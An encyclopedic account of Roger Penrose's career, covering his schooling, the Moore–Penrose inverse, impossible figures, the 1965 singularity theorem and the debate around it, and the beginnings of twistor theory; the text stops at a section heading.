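# Roger Penrose's career in mathematics, physics and the debate over minds and computers

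## Education and first posts, 1931 to 1964

Roger Penrose (born 8 August 1931) is an English mathematician and mathematical physicist. His 1965 theorem on the collapse of stars changed the study of black holes and earned him half of the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics. He also founded twistor theory, which treats light rays as more basic than points, and discovered pairs of tiles that can cover a plane only in patterns that never repeat. From the 1980s he argued that human understanding is not computation. All four lines of work have roots in the 1950s, when Penrose was a research student in pure mathematics and also attended lectures on other subjects.

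### Family and school

Penrose came from a family of doctors and scientists who liked geometry. His father, Lionel Penrose, was a medical geneticist. When Roger was born, Lionel was in Colchester, Essex, studying whether inheritance or environment mattered more in mental illness. His mother, Margaret Leathes, was a doctor. His brother Oliver, two years older but four years ahead at school, went into physics, and his younger brother Jonathan won the British chess championship ten times.

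In 1939 the family moved to Canada, where Lionel took a hospital post in London, Ontario, for the war years. In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Interview with Roger Penrose, March 2021* (2021), Penrose remembered looking at a surface of hexagonal tiles there and asking his father whether the pattern could cover the whole world. Lionel answered that hexagons could not, but pentagons could. Twelve pentagons form a solid, the dodecahedron, and father and son spent a good deal of time building models of this kind.

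At school, Penrose did not remember his multiplication tables and worked them out each time, so he lost track in mental arithmetic tests, and one teacher moved him down a class. A later teacher let him take as long as he liked, and Penrose told the mathematician Andrew Hodges that he then scored about 98 per cent (University of Oxford, 2014).

The family returned to England in 1945. Oliver was clearly going to be a physicist and Jonathan a chess player, so their parents counted on Roger to continue the family's medical tradition, and he expected to do so. When Penrose was about sixteen, the headmaster of University College School in London asked each boy which subjects he wanted to study for the last two years. Penrose chose biology, chemistry and mathematics, but the school did not allow biology and mathematics together. He would not give up mathematics, so he took physics instead of biology.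 His parents were annoyed. In Bhavana's *… to talk of Twistors, Tilings and many a thing*, an interview from about 2001, he said his medical career "had just disappeared in one stroke". He then attended University College London, where he paid no fees because his father was a professor there, and took a first-class degree in mathematics in 1952.

### Cambridge and three courses outside the thesis

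That autumn Penrose began research at St John's College, Cambridge, under W. V. D. Hodge. His field was algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Michael Atiyah, later one of the leading mathematicians of the century, was also a student of Hodge's, and for a while Penrose assumed, with some alarm, that all research students were as able as he was. Penrose had also expected algebraic geometry to be geometrical, but found that it was mostly algebra. After a year Hodge decided that Penrose's problems were too far from his own, and John Todd took over as supervisor.

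MacTutor's *Roger Penrose* and Cambridge Network both date the thesis, "Tensor Methods in Algebraic Geometry", to 1957. The introduction to the Bhavana interview gives 1958, which looks like a slip. Tensors are arrays of numbers that describe geometrical quantities, and mathematicians usually write them as letters with many small indices. Hodge filled the blackboard with these indices in his lectures. To follow them, Penrose drew each tensor as a blob with arms and legs, and joined an arm to a leg wherever the ordinary notation would sum over a shared index. He did much of the thesis work in such pictures, but the finished thesis contains no diagrams.

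In his first year he also attended three courses unrelated to his research topic, and he returned to their subjects throughout his career.

Hermann Bondi lectured on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In this theory, space and time form a four-dimensional space-time, in which each point is a place at a particular moment. Matter and energy curve space-time. A planet orbiting the sun follows the straightest possible path through curved space-time, without a separate force pulling it.

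The light cone of an event consists of all the directions in space-time that light can take through it. If a flash of light goes off at the event, a diagram with time running upwards and one dimension of space left out shows the flash as a circle that grows as it rises, tracing out a cone. A second cone below the event holds the light arriving from the past. No influence travels faster than light, so an event can affect only what lies on or inside its upper cone, and can be affected only by what lies on or inside its lower cone. In curved space-time the cones at different events need not line up, and gravity can tip them so far that light from some region never escapes.

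Paul Dirac lectured on quantum mechanics, the theory of matter on the scale of atoms. Its central rule is superposition. If a particle can be in either of two states, it can also be in a combination of them, each weighted by a complex number (one that may involve the square root of minus one). Dirac used the example of a piece of chalk, which by this rule could be in a superposition of lying here and lying over there, though nobody has ever seen chalk do so. Penrose recalled that his mind wandered just as Dirac explained why nobody sees this. He caught something about energy, could not see how it answered the question, and told Hodges that it had "worried me ever since".

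In the second term Dirac spent a week on two-component spinors, mathematical objects that describe the spin of particles such as the electron and behave a little like square roots of vectors. Penrose had tried and failed to learn about them from books. Dirac's lectures made the subject clear to him, and spinors became his main tool when he turned to relativity.

The third course, by the logician S. W. P. Steen, dealt with the limits of proof and computation. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, following a fixed list of rules. Turing machines can work out anything an ordinary computer program can, given enough tape and time. But Alan Turing proved that some well-defined questions are non-computable, meaning that no Turing machine can answer them correctly in every case. For example, no single machine can decide, for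 every machine and every input, whether the computation will ever stop.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorem about formal systems, in which proofs proceed from stated axioms by mechanical rules. He proved that if such a system is consistent, includes enough arithmetic and has axioms that can be listed mechanically, some arithmetical truths are unprovable in it. He constructed, inside the system, a statement of arithmetic that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of it. If there were a proof, the system could also prove the statement's negation and would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of the statement, so the statement is true.

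Penrose had heard of the theorem before and disliked it, because he took it to mean that some mathematics was out of reach. Steen's account changed his view. Someone who relies on a system's proofs must also believe that the system is consistent, and can then see that Gödel's statement is true, although the system cannot prove it. Until then Penrose had assumed that thinking was a kind of computation, mainly, he said, because he could think of nothing else it might be. He came away believing that mathematical understanding involves something no computation captures. He did not set out this belief in a book until 1989.

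### Dennis Sciama and the move towards physics

Penrose gave much of the credit for his turn to physics to Dennis Sciama, a Cambridge cosmologist and a friend of his brother Oliver. They had met before Penrose moved to Cambridge, when he asked Sciama a question about the steady-state theory, which holds that the universe has always existed and that new matter appears to fill the gaps as it expands. Sciama supported the theory but seems not to have considered the point, and Penrose thought this was why Sciama took an interest in him. Sciama kept him informed about developments in physics and tried to persuade him to change subject, though Penrose never formally did.

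Some of this teaching took place in Sciama's car, on fast drives to see plays at Stratford. Sciama held to Mach's principle, that a body's resistance to being pushed or spun comes from the distant stars, and he would point out their influence as the car swung round a corner. Penrose took the idea to its extreme by imagining the stars removed one by one until only a few electrons remained. He asked what it could then mean to say that an electron was spinning about one axis rather than another. With no background to supply directions, only the total spin when particles came together would be left. From this he developed spin networks, diagrams in which directions in space are meant to emerge from the rules for combining spins. They drew on the same pictorial algebra as the thesis.

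In the late 1950s Sciama persuaded Penrose to go to London to hear David Finkelstein lecture on what are now called black holes, which started Penrose on the work that led to the 1965 theorem. At an early relativity conference at Royaumont, near Paris, Sciama gave up part of his own hour so that Penrose, then hardly known in the field, could present his spinor methods.

### The generalised inverse of a matrix

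Meanwhile the mathematics went on, and one early paper has been in use ever since. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. One can write a set of linear equations as *Ax* = *b*, where the matrix *A* holds the coefficients, *x* the unknowns and *b* the numbers on the right-hand side. If *A* is square and none of its columns is a combination of the others, it has an inverse, and multiplying *b* by the inverse gives the solution. Other matrices have no inverse in this sense. In 1955 Penrose proved that every matrix *A*, whatever its shape, has exactly one partner *X* that satisfies four equations:

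- *AXA* = *A*
- *XAX* = *X*
- (*AX*)\* = *AX*
- (*XA*)\* = *XA*

The asterisk means swapping a matrix's rows and columns and replacing any complex entries with their conjugates. The first two equations ensure that *X* undoes *A* as far as possible. The other two make *AX* and *XA* perpendicular projections, like the casting of a stick's shadow when the sun is directly overhead. When *A* has an ordinary inverse, *X* is that inverse.

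For a given *A*, at most one matrix satisfies the equations. Suppose *X* and *Y* both do. Then *AX* = *AYAX* = (*AY*)\*(*AX*)\* = (*AXAY*)\* = (*AY*)\* = *AY*, and the same steps on the other side give *XA* = *YA*. Hence *X* = *XAX* = *XAY* = *YAY* = *Y*.

The use of the generalized inverse *X* is clearest when equations conflict. For example, no number satisfies both *x* = 3 and 2*x* = 4, since the second gives *x* = 2. The coefficients form the column *A* = (1, 2). For a single column of real numbers, *X* is the same numbers written as a row and divided by the sum of their squares, here 1 + 4 = 5, so *X* is the row (1/5, 2/5). Applying *X* to the right-hand sides, 3 and 4, gives *x* = 3/5 + 8/5 = 11/5. The left-hand sides then differ from the right-hand sides by 4/5 and 2/5, and the squares of these errors add up to 4/5. No other value of *x* gives a smaller total; *x* = 2 gives 1 and *x*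 = 3 gives 4. Statisticians call minimizing this total the method of least squares. Penrose connected the method to the generalized inverse in 1956, in *On best approximate solutions of linear matrix equations*.

The American mathematician E. H. Moore had already described this inverse in 1920, but his notation was so peculiar that his work was being forgotten during his own lifetime, as Ben-Israel (2002) explains in *The Moore of the Moore–Penrose Inverse*. Arne Bjerhammar rediscovered it in 1951 for use in land surveying calculations. According to Ben-Israel and Greville (2003), in *Generalized Inverses*, Penrose added the proof that the four equations determine it uniquely, and the subject grew rapidly afterwards. Ben-Israel (1986), in *Generalized inverses of matrices*, counted about 2,000 articles and 15 books in the three decades after the 1955 paper. The inverse is now called the Moore–Penrose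 inverse.

### Impossible figures

In 1954 Penrose went to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam, where a speaker he knew recommended an exhibition by the Dutch graphic artist M. C. Escher. According to *The Psychologist*, the prints that excited him most were *House of Stairs* and *Relativity*, in which "up" differs from one staircase to another. He tried to draw something impossible himself and came up with the tribar, a triangle of three solid bars in which each pair seems to meet at a right angle. His father, Lionel, then devised a staircase of four flights round the top of a rectangular tower, on which a walker could climb for ever and keep passing the same spot. They published both designs in the *British Journal of Psychology*, whose editor was a friend of Lionel's.

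In *Impossible Objects*, Penrose and Penrose (1958) attributed the trick to how the parts are joined, since each part is an acceptable picture of an ordinary solid object. The staircase is the simplest example. Any one flight could exist, and so could any two or three in a row. The contradiction appears only over the full circuit, because every flight leads upwards and yet the fourth brings the walker back to the starting point.

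The tribar works the same way, with distance in place of height. Penrose gave an exact account of it more than thirty years later in *On the Cohomology of Impossible Figures*. A drawing does not show how far away an object is, because a small object nearby can look identical to a large one further off. If the tribar is cut into three L-shaped corners, each can be placed at some distance from the eye, and each join then has a ratio between the distances of the two ends that should meet. Moving a corner nearer or further changes two of the ratios in opposite ways, so the product of all three stays the same. For a real triangular frame that product is one, and the corners can be placed so that all the ends meet. The tribar's product is a different number, so at least one join always fails. Cohomology is the branch of mathematics that measures failures of this kind, where pieces fit their neighbours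 but not the whole, and Penrose had by then already used it in twistor theory.

The Penroses sent their paper to Escher, who used the staircase in *Ascending and Descending* (1960) and the triangle in *Waterfall*. Penrose later met Escher and left him a puzzle of identical wooden pieces. *Ghosts*, which Penrose believed was Escher's last picture, uses the shape of those pieces in twelve orientations. Neither the Penroses nor Escher knew that the triangle had been drawn before. Illusions Index's *Impossible Triangle* credits the first one to the Swedish artist Oscar Reutersvärd, who is said to have doodled it in a Latin class in 1934.

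### Posts in Britain and America

Penrose spent 1956–57 as an assistant lecturer in pure mathematics at Bedford College, London, then returned to St John's on a three-year research fellowship. His publications began to shift towards relativity. In a two-page paper of 1959, he showed that a sphere passing at close to the speed of light still has a circular outline, although relativity was widely thought to make it look squashed. The outline stays circular because the change from one observer's view of the sky to another's always turns circles into circles. In 1960 he published "A spinor approach to general relativity", which rewrote the mathematics of curved space-time using the spinors he had learnt about from Dirac.

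He worked in the United States from 1959 to 1961 on a NATO fellowship. He went first to Princeton to work with John Wheeler, a leading figure in the revival of general relativity, and then to Syracuse University, where he shared an office with the physicist Engelbert Schücking. From 1961 to 1963 he was a research associate at King's College London. He also continued to work in pure mathematics, and in 1961 published a paper with Henry Whitehead and Christopher Zeeman on fitting curved spaces into flat ones. In 1962 he and the American relativist Ezra Newman published a spinor-based method for studying gravitational waves.

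He spent 1963–64 as a visiting associate professor at the University of Texas at Austin, where he conceived the idea of twistors. He returned to London in 1964 as Reader at Birkbeck College.

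## The 1965 singularity theorem, the work with Hawking and the Nobel Prize

Penrose found his best-known theorem in the autumn of 1964, soon after he arrived at Birkbeck. It settled a question that had been open since 1939, which was whether a collapsing star really ends in a singularity or does so only in models where the star is perfectly spherical. Penrose became professor of applied mathematics at Birkbeck in 1966 and moved to Oxford in 1973.

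### The collapse of a perfect sphere

In 1931 Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar calculated that a burnt-out star more than about one and a half times the Sun's mass cannot support its own weight as a white dwarf. In 1939 J. Robert Oppenheimer and his student Hartland Snyder worked out what general relativity predicts for a star that nothing can hold up. They treated the star as an exactly spherical ball of dust, meaning matter without pressure. In their model, all the grains fall straight to the centre and arrive together, and the density and the curvature of space-time become infinite. *The 1965 Penrose singularity theorem* (Senovilla and Garfinkle, 2014) explains that someone falling with the dust reaches this end in a finite time. A distant observer sees the star's light grow redder as its surface approaches a certain radius, but never sees the surface cross it.

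That radius is 2*Gm*/*c*², where *G* is the gravitational constant, *m* the mass and *c* the speed of light. For the Sun it is about 3 kilometres. One quantity becomes infinite at this radius in the coordinates that Karl Schwarzschild used in 1916 to describe gravity outside a spherical body, and many physicists took this for a real singularity. Georges Lemaître showed in 1933 that the infinity came from the coordinates, but the confusion lasted for decades.

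In January 1959 Sciama drove Penrose to a lecture by David Finkelstein that cleared the matter up for him. In Finkelstein's coordinates space-time is smooth at this radius, but the light cones tip inwards. Light sent outwards from exactly this radius stays there, and light sent outwards from further in still falls towards the centre. The radius therefore marks an event horizon. The infinite curvature at the centre remains in any coordinates. In his Nobel lecture, *Black Holes, Cosmology and Space-Time Singularities*, Penrose (2020) recalled wondering afterwards whether there was a general theorem that an irregular collapse must also produce a singularity, though he had no idea how to prove one.

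There was good reason to doubt it, because in Oppenheimer and Snyder's model all the matter fell towards a single point. In a real star, which rotates and has lumps, the pieces might miss one another, swirl round and fly out again. In 1955 Amal Kumar Raychaudhuri had proved a singularity theorem without assuming spherical symmetry, but it applied only to dust that does not rotate.

The question became pressing in the early 1960s, when astronomers discovered quasars. These gave out perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as a galaxy, yet their brightness changed within hours or days, so they could hardly be larger than the solar system. Gravitational collapse was one possible explanation. In 1963, however, the Soviet physicists Evgeny Lifshitz and Isaak Khalatnikov published an argument that singularities occur only in special cases. Penrose read their paper and missed its serious mistake,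 but he distrusted the method and decided to think about the problem geometrically.

### The trapped surface

Penrose was then living in Stanmore, on the northern edge of London, where he walked in the woods and imagined himself inside a collapsing star. He concluded that no measurement at a single point could show that the collapse had become irreversible, so he needed a criterion that covered a whole region.

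Penrose had already studied one of the tools he needed, the boundary of a future, in a paper on the structure of space-time at infinity. This boundary separates the events that a given point or region can influence from those it cannot. He suspected that it would help with collapse, but he did not yet have a general definition of a collapse past the point of no return.

The idea for the proof came to Penrose near Birkbeck, on a walk with the relativist Ivor Robinson. They stopped talking while they crossed a road and started again on the other side. After Robinson left, Penrose felt oddly elated and could not think why. He told Nobel Prize Outreach that he went back over his day from breakfast until he reached the crossing and remembered the idea, which had come to him while he was watching the traffic. He returned to his office and sketched a proof.

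Penrose's idea was the trapped surface. When a sphere gives off a flash of light all over at one instant, one part of the flash normally moves inwards as a shrinking sphere and the other moves outwards as a growing one. If gravity is strong enough, the outgoing part shrinks too. A closed surface is trapped if this happens everywhere on it. The surface must be closed because, even in space-time without gravity, light leaving a small patch of surface can converge on both sides, but such patches never join up into a closed surface.

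Under this definition, a trapped surface does not have to be round. If the light converges by a definite amount all over a closed surface, it will still converge after a slight change in the geometry. A trapped surface also does not require extremely dense matter. Penrose later pointed out that the stars in the middle of a large galaxy could form one while they were still well apart, so an unknown force between tightly packed particles could not be relied on to prevent it.

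### The theorem and its proof

One of the theorem's three assumptions is that matter and energy never make a beam of light spread out. Penrose compared their effect to that of a magnifying glass, which focuses light. In general relativity, the assumption holds as long as no light ray meets negative energy.

Another assumption is that space-time contains a non-compact Cauchy surface. A Cauchy surface is a slice through the whole of space-time at a kind of instant, which every light ray and every possible particle history crosses exactly once. Conditions on the slice then determine everything before and after it. "Non-compact" means here that space goes on without limit instead of closing up on itself like the surface of a ball. The remaining assumption is that there is a trapped surface.

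Penrose concluded that at least one light ray from the trapped surface cannot be continued beyond a finite affine length, which is measured on a scale chosen so that the ray's direction vector stays constant as it moves along the ray. Mathematicians use affine length because no time passes along a light ray and the ordinary space-time distance along it is zero.

Penrose argued by contradiction. Suppose that every light ray can be continued for ever. Take a narrow bundle of rays leaving the trapped surface, and let θ be the rate at which its cross-section grows, as a fraction of its area. Since the surface is trapped, θ starts out negative. Raychaudhuri's equation, combined with the assumption about focusing, gives

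dθ/dλ ≤ −θ²/2,

where λ is the affine length. It follows that 1/θ rises by at least a half for every unit of λ. If θ starts at −*w*, then 1/θ starts at −1/*w* and reaches zero by λ = 2/*w* at the latest. There θ runs off to minus infinity, which means that neighbouring rays have met. Light sent inwards from an ordinary sphere of radius *R* is a simple check. Its area shrinks at the rate *w* = 2/*R*, and the formula puts the focus at a distance 2/*w* = *R*, the centre of the sphere.

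As this example shows, focusing alone does not produce a contradiction. The contradiction comes from the boundary of the trapped surface's future, which consists of light rays that leave the surface at right angles. A ray stays on the boundary only until it meets neighbouring rays. Beyond that point, something slower than light could have made the same journey, so the ray has passed into the interior of the future. Each ray therefore supplies only a finite stretch of the boundary. Since the trapped surface is closed and finite, the whole boundary is a closed, finite, three-dimensional space without an edge.

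Possible histories of particles can fill space-time, with one through each event and none crossing. Following these histories from the boundary to the Cauchy surface makes an exact copy of the boundary there. The copy is finite and has no edge, but any finite part of an infinite space must have an edge, as a rug on an endless floor does. This contradiction means that at least one ray must stop before it comes to a focus. Penrose's original version of this last step was clumsier. The American physicist Charles Misner suggested the argument from particle histories, and Penrose used it in all his later accounts.

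The proof does not solve Einstein's equations or assume any symmetry. It also answers the objection to the 1939 model. Senovilla (2022), in *The influence of Penrose's singularity theorem in General Relativity*, points out that the perfectly spherical collapse produces trapped surfaces, so a collapse that starts out slightly irregular must produce them too. But this generality weakens the conclusion. Raychaudhuri could say that the density of his dust became infinite, and where. Penrose's proof shows only that some ray stops, not which ray or what stops it.

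The three-page paper appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in January 1965. Penrose told Academia Europaea's *Special interview with Sir Roger Penrose* (2021) that people at first regarded the result with suspicion. At a conference in London that autumn, Igor Novikov tried to present the 1963 Soviet result, and Misner pointed out that it contradicted the theorem. Lifshitz and Khalatnikov later found their mistake and, with Vladimir Belinskii, published the opposite conclusion.

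### Hawking and the Big Bang

Penrose was the sole author of the 1965 paper. Stephen Hawking, then one of Sciama's research students, missed Penrose's first talk on it, at King's College London in late 1964, but attended the repeat that Sciama requested in Cambridge early in 1965. Afterwards Penrose went through the details privately with Hawking and George Ellis, who had been looking for a way to show that the Big Bang had to be a singularity.

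Hawking saw that Penrose's argument also works backwards in time. In an expanding, nearly uniform universe, light rays traced into the past from a large enough sphere converge on both sides. Such a sphere is trapped towards the past, so some ray must have a beginning. Hawking published this within months and developed it in a series of papers up to 1967. One version required only a single event whose past light cone starts to close up again. He and Ellis used the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, to argue that our own past meets this condition.

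The joint theorem of 1970 covered nearly all of these results. Instead of requiring a Cauchy surface, Hawking and Penrose assumed only that no path through space-time leads back into its own past. They could also replace the trapped surface with a finite, closed universe or an event whose light cone closes up again. But they needed a stronger assumption about energy and another that rules out certain exceptionally regular space-times. Their conclusion was also slightly less specific, since the path that ends may be that of a particle rather than light.

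### The Nobel Prize and cosmic censorship

In October 2020 Penrose received half of the Nobel Prize in Physics. According to the citation, he had discovered that black hole formation is "a robust prediction" of general relativity. Reinhard Genzel and Andrea Ghez shared the other half for showing, by tracking the orbits of stars, that something very massive and compact lies at the centre of our galaxy.

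The theorem does not prove everything in the Nobel citation. A black hole is a region from which nothing can reach a distant observer, and its boundary is an event horizon. The theorem implies that a light ray stops, but not that a horizon hides the place where it does. Without a horizon, the singularity would be naked, meaning that it could be seen from far away. Some exact solutions of Einstein's equations have naked singularities, such as Schwarzschild's solution with a negative mass, although nobody expects to find a negative mass in nature.

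In 1969 Penrose asked whether there was a "cosmic censor" that hides every singularity behind a horizon. The conjecture that there is one, at least for singularities formed by collapse from ordinary starting conditions, is now called cosmic censorship. The restriction is needed because a very finely adjusted collapse might produce a naked singularity, one without a horizon, that the slightest disturbance would remove. Penrose returned to the issue in his Nobel lecture, saying he had shown that the occurrence of singularities was robust, but not necessarily that of black holes. He thought the conjecture was probably right but knew of no proof.

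Landsman (2021), in *Singularities, black holes, and cosmic censorship*, concludes that deriving black holes requires both the theorem and cosmic censorship, and that Penrose "arguably" did not quite achieve what the committee credited him with. Senovilla finds the committee's wording defensible if it refers to all of Penrose's work on relativity, but incorrect if it refers to the theorem alone. Both think Penrose deserved the prize. Apart from the theorem, he had introduced the trapped surface, identified cosmic censorship as the missing step and supplied much of the mathematics for defining a horizon.

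The theorem also assumes a trapped surface without explaining how one forms. Between 1991 and 2009 Demetrios Christodoulou proved that trapped surfaces can form where there were none before, even in empty space, if strong enough gravitational waves come to a focus. Landsman credits him with finally establishing that black holes, including their horizons, form in these cases. *Singularity-free gravitational collapse* (2023) reports that computer simulations also produce trapped surfaces, and says there is no plausible physical reason to doubt that they form, at least within general relativity.

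### Kerr's objection

The strongest recent criticism came from Roy Kerr, the New Zealand mathematician who in 1963 discovered the exact solution for a rotating black hole. In *Do Black Holes have Singularities?*, Kerr (2023) accepts that black holes exist and that trapped surfaces lead to light rays of finite affine length, but he denies that such rays must end in singularities, meaning places where the curvature is infinite or the geometry is no longer smooth.

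A rotating black hole has an outer and an inner horizon. Kerr imagines someone falling in along the axis of rotation and shining a torch backwards. Between the horizons, even this light is dragged inwards. Measured by the time coordinate of Kerr's solution, it approaches the inner horizon for ever without crossing it. Yet its affine length between the horizons is only 2√(*m*² − *a*²), where *m* is the mass and *a* the rotation per unit of mass, in units that make *G* and *c* equal to 1. The light meets no singularity there. Kerr believes that a real black hole contains an extremely dense but ordinary star inside the inner horizon.

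Brook and Stevens (2025), in *Penrose's singularity theorem and the Kerr space-time*, worked through a numerical example. They set *m* = 1 and *a* = 1/2, which puts the horizons at radii of 0.134 and 1.866, and checked that the surface at radius 0.866 is trapped. They then used a computer to trace a light ray inwards. It reached the inner horizon after a finite affine length, and nothing unusual happened there. If one takes space-time to end at this horizon, all of Penrose's assumptions hold and the ray is incomplete, as the theorem requires. But the curvature there is finite. In the equatorial plane, a standard measure of it equals 48/*r*⁶, which is about 8 million at the inner horizon and infinite only at *r* = 0. The ray is incomplete because the space-time was chosen to end at the horizon, and one can extend that space-time smoothly.

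Kerr is right on this point, and specialists had said so before him. Senovilla wrote in 2022 that nobody had established a definite link between incomplete rays and infinite curvature. He described a black hole that looks exactly like Schwarzschild's from outside, satisfies every assumption of the theorem and has finite curvature throughout. Penrose used the word "singular" for any space-time with incomplete rays, whether or not the curvature diverges. Landsman defends this usage with an argument from Hawking and Ellis that it is at least as objectionable for a freely falling observer's history to end after a finite time as for curvature to be infinite.

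Kerr's star inside the inner horizon is not a counterexample to Penrose's theorem, so his wider claim that the singularity theorems rest on "a foundation of sand" does not follow. The theorem assumes that space-time has a Cauchy surface, an initial slice that every influence must cross. Brook and Stevens show that any space-time continued past the inner horizon has no such surface, because influences can arrive there without crossing the initial slice. The theorem therefore implies nothing about what lies inside that horizon.

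The dispute therefore depends on whether real black holes have a smooth inner horizon, which there is reason to doubt. In 1973 Penrose and Michael Simpson found that small disturbances grow without limit at the inner horizon of an electrically charged black hole. Eric Poisson and Werner Israel reached a similar result in 1990 and argued that it also applies to rotating black holes. Brook and Stevens conclude that a real collapse may well produce a true curvature singularity where Kerr's solution has a smooth horizon. If so, the star that Kerr hopes for would lie beyond a place where the theory has already broken down.

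Romero (2026), in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, instead reads the theorem as a result about models. Under Penrose's assumptions, a description of space-time in general relativity must be incomplete, and a singularity is this defect in the description, not an object inside a black hole. He compares the result with Gödel's theorem, which also shows a limit of a formal theory. This reading fits what Penrose proved, but leaves open how a better theory would complete the description.

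### The smooth Big Bang and cyclic cosmology

The singularity theorems work equally well in both directions of time, but Penrose was puzzled that collapse should end in an extremely irregular singularity when the Big Bang was very smooth. He once asked the cosmologist James Peebles why nobody studied irregular beginnings, and Peebles replied, "because the universe is not like that". Penrose estimated the odds against such a smooth start occurring by chance at about *e* to the power 10¹²⁴ to one. For a long time he supposed that the explanation lay in a quantum theory of gravity that is not symmetric in time. Later he proposed the Weyl curvature hypothesis, which says that Weyl curvature was zero, or nearly zero, at the Big Bang. Weyl curvature is the part of curvature that matter does not directly fix; it distorts light like an astigmatic lens, and it grows as matter clumps together. The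 hypothesis gave no physical reason for the low initial value, and his search for one led him to conformal cyclic cosmology. In the very distant future, he suggests, almost nothing with mass will remain. Without mass there are no clocks and no scale of size, so a vast, cold universe is geometrically equivalent to a tiny, hot one and becomes the Big Bang of the next "aeon".

In 2010 Penrose and Vahe Gurzadyan claimed to have found traces of the previous aeon in the microwave background. They pointed to sets of concentric rings with unusually even temperature, which they attributed to collisions between giant black holes before the Big Bang. Within weeks Wehus and Eriksen; Moss, Scott and Zibin; and Hajian separately found that such rings are just as common in simulated skies based on standard cosmology. Penrose still defended the idea in his Nobel lecture, citing a Polish group's rings as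 support, along with a newer claim of warm spots left by evaporated black holes, to which he and his colleagues gave 99.98 per cent confidence. When Jow and Scott reanalysed the spots in 2020, allowing for the freedom to choose their size, the confidence fell to 87 per cent.

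## Twistor theory, Penrose tilings and the Oxford chair

Penrose held the Rouse Ball chair of mathematics at Oxford from 1973 until 1998. Much of his research there concerned twistors, an idea he had brought back from Texas a decade earlier. His best-known tilings date from his first years in the post, although he considered tiling a hobby.

### The Oxford group and the American posts

Michael Atiyah, Penrose's fellow student at Cambridge, returned to Oxford at about the same time. Before leaving Princeton, Atiyah had discussed Penrose with the physicist Freeman Dyson. According to the introduction to the Bhavana interview, Dyson admired Penrose's work on black holes but could not understand twistors, and suggested that Atiyah might learn what they were at Oxford. Atiyah did, and the geometers and relativists there began to work together. Penrose's students included Richard Ward, who extended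 twistor theory to the forces between particles, and Andrew Hodges, who developed a twistor version of the diagrams physicists use to calculate collisions.

From 1983 to 1987 Penrose held both the Oxford chair and the Lovett professorship at Rice University in Houston. MacTutor lists two more American posts, at Syracuse University until 1993 and then at Pennsylvania State University. He and Wolfgang Rindler wrote the two-volume *Spinors and Space-Time* (1984 and 1986), the standard reference work on his methods. He was knighted in 1994. He retired from the Oxford chair in 1998 and became Gresham Professor of Geometry in London.

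### The origin of twistors

In Austin in 1963, Penrose had the office next to Engelbert Schücking, his old office-mate from Syracuse. Schücking had explained to him the importance in quantum theory of separating waves of positive frequency, which have positive energy, from waves of negative frequency. For waves on a circle, this can be done neatly with complex numbers. The complex numbers form a plane, and adding a point at infinity closes it into the Riemann sphere. If the circle is the sphere's equator, the positive-frequency waves are those that extend smoothly, as complex functions, over one hemisphere, and the negative-frequency waves extend over the other. Penrose wanted a space that would divide waves in space-time in the same way.

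Penrose already suspected that he should start with light rays. His 1959 paper had used the fact that a change of observer turns circles in the sky into circles. The natural transformations of the Riemann sphere do the same, so an observer's sky is a Riemann sphere. This suggested to him that complex numbers, which are basic to quantum theory, are also built into relativity and appear when one considers light rays instead of points. The difficulty was that light rays form a five-dimensional family, while a complex space always has an even number of real dimensions. It takes three numbers to give a ray's position at a given instant and two more to give its direction.

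Ivor Robinson, then working in Dallas, had found the missing piece in solutions of the equations of electromagnetism based on families of light rays that fill all of space and twist around one another. After the assassination of President Kennedy in November 1963, Penrose joined colleagues from Austin and Dallas on a trip to San Antonio and the coast. István Ozsváth, who hardly spoke, drove him back, and Woit's *Penrose at The Portal* retells Penrose's account of how the silence gave him time to think. He realised that Robinson's families form a space with six real dimensions, or three complex ones. Ordinary light rays form the five-dimensional boundary in this space between families that twist to the right and families that twist to the left. This boundary corresponds to the equator. The twisting gave twistors their name, and Penrose published the first paper on them, "Twistor Algebra",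 in 1967.

### Light rays as points and events as lines

A twistor consists of four complex numbers, *Z*₀, *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and *Z*₃. Only their ratios matter here, so multiplying all four by the same number gives the same point of twistor space. Take an event at time *t* and position (*x*, *y*, *z*), in units that make the speed of light 1. The twistor and the event are incident, meaning that they belong together, if

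*Z*₀ = (*i*/√2) [(*t* + *z*)*Z*₂ + (*x* + *iy*)*Z*₃]

*Z*₁ = (*i*/√2) [(*x* − *iy*)*Z*₂ + (*t* − *z*)*Z*₃].

For a fixed event, *Z*₂ and *Z*₃ can take any values that are not both zero, and the equations then give *Z*₀ and *Z*₁. Since only the ratio of *Z*₂ to *Z*₃ matters, the twistors incident with the event form a line in the complex sense, which has the shape of a Riemann sphere. Each point on it is one of the light rays through the event, and together these rays make up the event's whole sky.

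Now suppose that the twistor is fixed and that two events are incident with it. Let *T*, *X*, *Y* and *Z* be the differences between their coordinates. Subtracting one event's equations from the other's leaves

(*T* + *Z*)*Z*₂ + (*X* + *iY*)*Z*₃ = 0

(*X* − *iY*)*Z*₂ + (*T* − *Z*)*Z*₃ = 0.

These equations have a solution other than *Z*₂ = *Z*₃ = 0 only if their determinant is zero, which means *T*² = *X*² + *Y*² + *Z*². This is the condition for light to travel between the two events. The argument also works in reverse, so two different events lie on the same light ray exactly when their lines in twistor space meet.

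For example, the event at the origin corresponds to the line *Z*₀ = *Z*₁ = 0. The event with *t* = *z* = 1 and *x* = *y* = 0 corresponds to the line *Z*₀ = *i*√2 *Z*₂, *Z*₁ = 0. The two lines meet at (0, 0, 0, 1), which is the light ray along the *z* axis. If the second event is instead at the origin's position but one unit later, the lines do not meet, because no light ray can pass through the same place at two different times.

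Most twistors are not incident with any real event. Those that are satisfy one further equation and make up the five-dimensional boundary of light rays. Atiyah, Dunajski and Mason (2017) explain in *Twistor theory at fifty* that the remaining twistors correspond to events with complex coordinates, or in real space-time to Robinson's twisting families. Penrose also gave them a physical meaning. A photon spins to the left or right about its direction of motion and has a certain energy, and its handedness and energy together supply the sixth dimension that a light ray alone lacks.

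Penrose's earlier spinor methods still required the points of space-time to be given in advance. Gajic, Lilani and Read point out in *Another philosophical look at twistor theory* that twistors make it possible to treat those points as derived. One can start with twistor space, define an event as a line in it, and use the intersections between lines to determine which events light can connect.

### From twistor functions to fields

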